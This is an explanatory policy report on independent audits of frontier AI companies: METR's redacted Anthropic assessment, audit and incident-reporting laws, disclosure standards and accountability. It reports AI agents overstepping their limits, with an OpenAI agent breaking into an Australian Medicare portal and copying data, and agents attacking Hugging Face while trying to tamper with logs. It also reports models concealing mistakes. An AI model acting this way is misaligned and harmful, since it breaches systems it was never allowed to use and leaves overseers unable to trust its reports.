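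METR also warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 given earlier in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. An outsider with access only to released models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

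METR was also able to compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been literally true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold.

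### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, a broader right than it had under the October agreement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

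Much of the redacted evidence in the Anthropic assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more harmful, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Redactions can also be nearly harmless. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, but METR employee Lucas Sato says none of this affected METR's conclusions.

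Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a strong argument for withholding a training method that a competitor could copy, but a much weaker one for withholding facts that would help a competitor little, such as how often staff have to correct the AI's work. Outsiders don't know how much of the missing evidence falls into each group. Because Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, they also can't tell how much it would have removed for safety alone.

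### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

The public shouldn't have to accept auditors' conclusions without evidence, but a company can provide some without publishing its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise information too sensitive to share directly, although auditors would then have to check that the summary omits nothing important.

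METR's assessment would benefit most from a second evaluator reading the redacted evidence. Anthropic could show it to AISI, for example, and let AISI say publicly whether it agrees with METR. This would test whether METR's conclusions depend on one team's interpretation, without revealing any training methods. Anthropic could also agree to release each redacted item after a fixed period unless it can show that the item is still dangerous, since a method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. Evaluators could state what they would have concluded from the publishable evidence alone. If METR's estimate were 1.4 without the secret evidence and 2 with it, readers would know how much the estimate depended on evidence they couldn't check.

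Companies also worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but few employees will criticise their managers in front of a colleague. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Developers could protect their secrets and still allow these interviews if observers checked how evaluators handle documents and devices but left the room during interviews.

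### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

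Some arithmetic supports him. If each of the six read 100 transcripts a day, they would read 3,000 in a five-day week, while Anthropic's monitoring system seems to examine at least 50 million. If they picked transcripts at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one transcript in 1,000. For a fault as rare as the intrusions in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, which occurred in about one run in 23,500, the chance would be only 12 per cent. They can use AI to search far more transcripts, but Anthropic's own AI search missed a set containing a serious incident.

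A small team can still settle particular questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took about 27 person-weeks, and METR concluded that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. Six people working 46 weeks a year could complete about ten investigations of that size. That may be enough to test the claims on which a company's risk report depends most, provided the evaluators choose those claims themselves, but it isn't enough to certify the whole company as safe.

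Readers also need to know what evaluators didn't examine, or they may assume that a clean report covers everything. Apollo says its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

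## What does the law require?

Anthropic agreed voluntarily to METR's 11-week examination. As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) to allow outside evaluation. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, but leaves outside evaluation to a voluntary code.

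| Regime | Who is covered | Role of outsiders | What developers publish | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | None in the act; testing under the code, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | European Commission | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Optional | Safety framework, report on each release | Attorney general | January 2026 |
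| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Optional | Much as in California | Attorney general and a new state office | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Annual audit of compliance | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Attorney general | January 2027; audits January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations; audits depend on revenue and spending | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Federal and some state attorneys general | Only a bill |

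### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. None of these duties requires an outside evaluator.

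Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test these models, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through this process. They can also skip the testing if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that this second exception could apply often. A developer can also make a failed search more likely by offering only a few days of access on strict terms. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

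Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model but publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator learns much more than the public. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a model used only inside the company that developed it may not be covered.

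### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The final version dropped the third-party audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules under it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

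On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Sen. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for assessing AI's safety risks.

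The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft would have created a commission to publish standards for auditors to apply, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. Developers do have one new reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

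### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the first American state law to require audits of frontier developers. Auditors will decide whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. They must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough power.

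The act lists the subjects a framework has to cover, including risks from models used only inside the company, but it doesn't specify how cautious the developer must be. OpenAI's threshold for automated AI research is much higher than Anthropic's, but an auditor could find both companies in full compliance. A developer can also make compliance easier by promising less. The audit will therefore be good evidence that a company follows its framework, but weak evidence that the framework is cautious enough.

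The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The act's definitions don't explain "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The developer must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. It can require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff, which were an important part of METR's work at Anthropic.

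Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each type of redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state also receives only the redacted copy. This is a serious weakness, because officials can't easily judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what was removed.

The act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could cover statements that are literally true, which ordinary fact-checking would not catch.

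*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that continuous auditing with deep access costs several million dollars a year, so a fine could cost less than a thorough audit. However, the act doesn't require an audit that thorough, and a company that openly skipped its audit would also harm its reputation.

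### Which incidents count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to tamper with logs, so an attorney general might argue that the attack qualified, but OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report.

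The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, removes the condition about injury. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, very probably including the Hugging Face attack. The deadline is also 72 hours, and also starts only when the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it began, so the deadline would have fallen on about 23 July, a week after Hugging Face told the public.

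### A federal bill that judges adequacy

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition would cover a heavily funded start-up that sells too little to fall under Illinois's audit rule.

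Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including those for models used internally. Auditors and verifiers would have a right to speak to staff and examine systems. Developers would have to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of what they publish.

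Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This principle is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose a verifier believes a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, which the verifier has to weigh against medical discoveries and higher productivity that nobody can predict well. If another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss is one life. Tests can't settle which verifier is right, so a private organisation would be making a judgment that voters might expect a government to make.

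A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to inform the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations.

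The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The first adequacy reports might therefore come 18 months or more after the bill became law.

### Will Congress override the states?

As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. On 19 November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would also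 add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps to build its successors. Since the current Congress ends in January, the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. At a debate that Keith (2026) covers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data they could use to do so. The argument is weaker for frontier safety because the three state laws closely resemble each other, Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, and small firms don't meet the $500 million revenue threshold.

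President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). State laws remain in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

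### Promises, and countries without a statute

Leading AI companies committed to independent external auditors in the White House Accord of 29 September, Tom's Guide reports. They also promised internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and imposes no penalties, whereas a company can be fined for missing an Illinois audit.

Public promises can still have legal consequences. The FTC, which has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, can act against deceptive business practices. If a company claimed that independent auditors had checked its controls when they hadn't, the agency might treat the claim as deceptive. It couldn't use that power to require an audit the company had never promised.

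No British statute requires frontier developers to submit models for testing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. These duties concern the effects of public services on society, so they leave out most of the dangers of internal use.

### What happened when New York City required audits

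New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

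If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. (It might still be breaking other laws against discrimination.)

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18, fewer than one in 20, had published audits. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide its tool isn't covered.

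The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants often don't know that software rejected them.

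The law therefore produced few audits, and even an audit that found serious problems could have no consequences. The shortage of audits should be less of a problem for frontier AI. Illinois will have only a handful of developers to watch, and from 2027 they must file a statement with the state to operate there. Revenue and computing power are also clearer criteria than whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision. Audits without consequences are more likely to recur, since an Illinois auditor could accurately report that a company had followed an inadequate framework.

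### Mandatory, licensed or voluntary?

Supporters of mandatory audits point out that companies could decline to take part in METR's Frontier Risk Report or withdraw silently. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaign group Secure AI Now, calls on Congress to require companies to provide what METR had to request. Schruers responds that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. This objection is strong against a law that makes auditors certify models as safe, because there is no agreed test for that, but much weaker against a law that guarantees access and publication, which needs no such test.

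Licensing is meant to avoid fixing the standard in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because licensed verifiers can change their methods as models change, while Congress would have to amend a detailed statute. But developers would still choose their verifier, which creates conflicts of interest. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator working on a similar proposal, said in the same debate that his state is considering how to prevent them. The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of losing a licence, which works only if the Commerce Department can recognise a poor assessment. The department would need much of the expertise that licensing was meant to leave to the private sector.

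AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases. AVERI wants clearer audit provisions and wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The original bill could have displaced Illinois's audits before any licensed verifier had started work.

The best argument for voluntary practice is that METR's current terms at Anthropic give it more access than Illinois law guarantees, especially to staff. A company that fears fines may be less open, and its lawyers may tell employees to answer only what the auditor asks. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and is most likely to do so when the findings are bad. Access can also vary between companies that made similar pledges, as OpenAI's narrower terms show.

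Developers can give evaluators more access than the law requires, so a legal minimum doesn't rule out arrangements like METR's. But it could weaken them if companies came to treat the minimum as sufficient. The FRONTIER Act would make this easier to notice, because licensed verifiers would have to describe every material limit on their access. Illinois only requires auditors to state their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers may never learn what auditors asked for and didn't get.

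## What is published, and can outsiders check it?

Readers can download a lot of material about frontier AI models for free. Developers choose the tests in their system cards, although the cards may include results from outside evaluators. The public version of a risk report may omit evidence that the private version includes. Evaluators and government institutes such as AISI publish their own findings, sometimes after a company has removed parts. METR's 2026 list of updates included four reviews of risk reports, two summaries of pre-release tests, and two accounts of attempts to defeat a company's internal monitoring. All four reviews were of Anthropic's reports. The public has therefore seen more criticism of Anthropic's arguments than of other developers' arguments, partly because Anthropic let METR examine its reports.

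Benchmark tables are the easiest of these to check, because anyone with a paid account can rerun a public test on a released model. In mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But a single score for general ability is little help in judging any particular danger.

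### Checking two published claims

An outsider might want to check two claims. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and that a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misbehaviour. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before.

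| What an outsider needs | OpenAI's 34 flags | METR's factor of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Described, but the conversations are private | An index that combines many benchmarks |
| Harness | Outlined; another model simulated the tools | Anthropic supplied the scores of unreleased models |
| Sample size | 54,218 tasks | Includes three new models that finished training from July to October |
| Uncertainty | Readers can calculate part of it from the counts | Interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and results of other analyses |
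| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | Codenames for the unreleased models |
| Safeguards | Simulated tools, so the flags count attempts and not actual harm | Little bearing on a benchmark score |
| Who approved the text | OpenAI | METR, but Anthropic could redact it |

Readers can use OpenAI's counts to estimate the effect of chance. If the flags are independent, the 95 per cent range around the count of 34 is about 24 to 47, so the difference from the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 flags is very unlikely to be due to chance. This range doesn't account for the monitor's mistakes, and outsiders can't regrade the endings without the conversations.

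METR's estimate comes with a fuller account of its uncertainty, but outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks on models they don't have. They also may not be able to match the results to a model that Anthropic releases later. METR calls the newest models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic uses different codenames internally. METR discloses the redactions at the top of its assessment.

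Even careful evaluators can leave out a basic fact. METR's report on GPT-5 didn't make clear which version METR had tested. In an online discussion, Sato confirmed that it was "gpt-5-thinking", agreed that the report should have said so, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer.

### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main models. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company publishes the sources of its training data or the energy it used. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*,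 2025).

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The overall average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the latest fall because the criteria had changed. The selection of companies had changed too. Judging by the published group averages, leaving out the newcomers Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI would raise the 2025 average to about 45. But some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

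Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluation results but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Without this information, readers can't rule out contamination like that in SWE-bench Verified.

The index records whether a company has published something, not whether its model is safe. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores also reflect effort. The 2025 edition covered models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it is weak evidence about the system cards of late 2026. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. If that is right, companies can also choose to disclose less,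 as several did in 2025.

### What a standard statement should contain

AI companies have no common standard for what to disclose, so OpenAI used its own voluntary framework, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Under that framework, OpenAI revealed six incidents in September that it had not previously reported, including cases where models concealed mistakes and uploaded files to the public internet.

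Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide a report template based on business accounting practice. They tried their framework on two systems, one that tags business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. This is encouraging early evidence for ordinary AI systems, but neither case involved the secrecy or the dangers of a frontier model.

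METR's reports already contain part of a standard statement. Its Frontier Risk Report gives the exact dates of the assessment and says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report also found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly.

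Readers need more than a statement about redactions, because a company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. Yet the report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. It did identify the survey as one of the weak points in the argument, so a reader who looked only for redactions would have missed an important gap.

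A standard statement should therefore contain at least the following:

- **Scope:** the claim under test, the dates, the exact model version, harness and safeguards, and any important questions the evaluators left out.
- **Tests:** every test the evaluators ran, including those they abandoned, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- **Access:** what the evaluators saw, how long they had, and what they requested but didn't get.
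- **Private evidence:** which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.
- **Redactions:** who could demand them, on what grounds, roughly how much they removed, and whether they affect the conclusions.
- **Independence:** who chose and paid the evaluators, who saw the draft, and what changed as a result.
- **Expiry:** which changes to the model or its use would make the findings out of date.

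Most of this would fit on a page or two without revealing how to train a model. Companies might object most to the list of refused requests, but without it readers can't tell whether the evaluators looked and found no problem or had no chance to look.

### Open evidence or trusted auditors?

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the industry is discussing audits too early. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring that risk. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible.

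Cotra gives three reasons to publish. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety work to try it themselves, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists, who would gain less than employees from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

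Cotra's argument is strongest when experts might interpret the same evidence differently, such as when a model misbehaves less in tests after further training. Other researchers can't settle what the drop means from an evaluator's conclusion alone. The argument depends on enough outsiders having the time and skill to use the evidence, and on evaluators being able to publish it without revealing how to build more capable models. She concedes that complete openness isn't possible. Her team's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code used in its analysis.

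Sam McCandlish's argument that openness would help competitors go faster is strongest when the safety evidence is itself a trade secret. It depends on competitors not already knowing Anthropic's methods, and on Anthropic having removed little besides those methods. But ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A figure for the speed of progress is much less useful to a competitor than a description of its cause, although a detailed breakdown might reveal which methods work best. The argument is weaker still for evidence about monitoring, because everyone benefits if competitors copy a better monitor.

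Brundage and colleagues agree that some details should stay secret, and add that many are hard to interpret without expertise. They conclude that transparency alone can't justify trust, and that independent auditors should examine the private evidence and publish conclusions others can rely on. Such audits work best for factual questions that can be answered by an established method but whose full answers would be dangerous to publish. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company protects its model weights properly without revealing its defences to thieves.

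The comparison with financial auditing holds only if auditors are competent and independent and have agreed criteria to apply. Frontier AI still lacks such criteria. Until it has them, companies should publish the evidence by default and have to justify each exception. Auditors would still be needed to check whatever stays secret.

### Three favourable results out of ten

Accurate but incomplete evidence can also mislead readers. Suppose a developer runs ten evaluations and publishes only the three with favourable results. Each evaluation has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 30 per cent chance if it is dangerous, and the results are independent. Before seeing any results, the reader thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

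A reader who believes that the developer ran only three evaluations can calculate that a safe model would pass all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and a dangerous one with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. Three passes are therefore 27 times as likely from a safe model, so the reader should be about 96 per cent confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose the reader knows that the developer ran ten evaluations and would publish three favourable results whenever it had them. A safe model would almost always produce at least three, but a dangerous one would do so 62 per cent of the time. The reader's confidence that the model is safe should therefore rise only from 50 to 62 per cent. If the developer had run 20 evaluations, even a dangerous model would produce at least three favourable results 96 per cent of the time, so publishing three would be almost no evidence of safety.

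A reader who saw all ten results would conclude the opposite. Each of the seven unfavourable results is seven times as likely from a dangerous model (70 per cent against 10). Together, the ten results favour the model being dangerous by 7⁷ / 27, or about 30,000 to 1.

A developer can cause this problem without meaning to deceive anyone. If its staff look for bugs mainly in tests with unwelcome results, they will find more reasons to discard those tests. Real evaluations are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but readers would still need to know how many tests the developer ran.

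The developer could supply that number by registering its tests in advance, in a dated public list that gives the model version, harness, number of runs and pass mark for each evaluation. If it registered ten evaluations and published results for three, readers would know that seven were missing and could assume the worst unless the developer explained why. If it registered only three and published all the results, readers could justifiably be 96 per cent confident on the assumptions above. Registration also lets readers see which result deserves the most weight, as it did in the biology trial.

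Some tests have to stay secret, because developers might otherwise train their models to pass them. A developer could deposit a sealed list of these tests with an auditor or a government institute. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The hash wouldn't stop the developer from preparing several lists and revealing only the one that turned out best, so the developer should also number its registrations publicly.

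Registration only partly suits red teaming. Red teamers have to change their approach as they learn, so they can register their goal and time limit but not each attack. A developer could also try a test privately and register it only if the model did well. To catch this, an auditor would need the company's computing records to compare the tests the company ran with the ones it registered.

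## Who can question the results and make them count?

A developer could register every test, publish every result and still ignore anyone who objected. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For frontier AI, the actor is usually a company, and the forum might be a parliament, a regulator, a court or the public.

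Publication alone gives readers only an explanation. A reader who finds a gap in a system card can't make the company answer questions about it, and one who judges the company badly can do little except stop buying its products. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop when the news is bad.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account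 or password. The agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that it also copied unpublished health statistics, which were totals without personal information.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
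| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

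The breach went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia, and the public found out 14 days after that. Under a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia 26 days sooner, if the law's definition of an incident covered the breach. As with the false police tip in Philadelphia, the longest delay came before the company had found the problem.

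OpenAI sent its notice to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. On 18 September, its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so it had less reason to keep the weakness secret from attackers. Both parties had reasons to avoid embarrassment, and the public depended on them for news of the incident.

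### What the hearing asked

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry had asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California to testify.

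Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it was better to give partial information early. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee was therefore questioning OpenAI about a breach it knew of only because OpenAI had reported it.

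The committee also learned that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The company was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further cases involving Australian websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

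Members of parliament can't check such claims themselves. They could have asked how many planted incidents each search had caught, but they would need technical help to judge the answer. Embedded evaluators could supply that help if their contracts let them brief a parliament.

Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting and acknowledged that it was currently up to them whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. By Bovens's definition, this was the weakest part of the relationship, because OpenAI had no obligation to explain itself.

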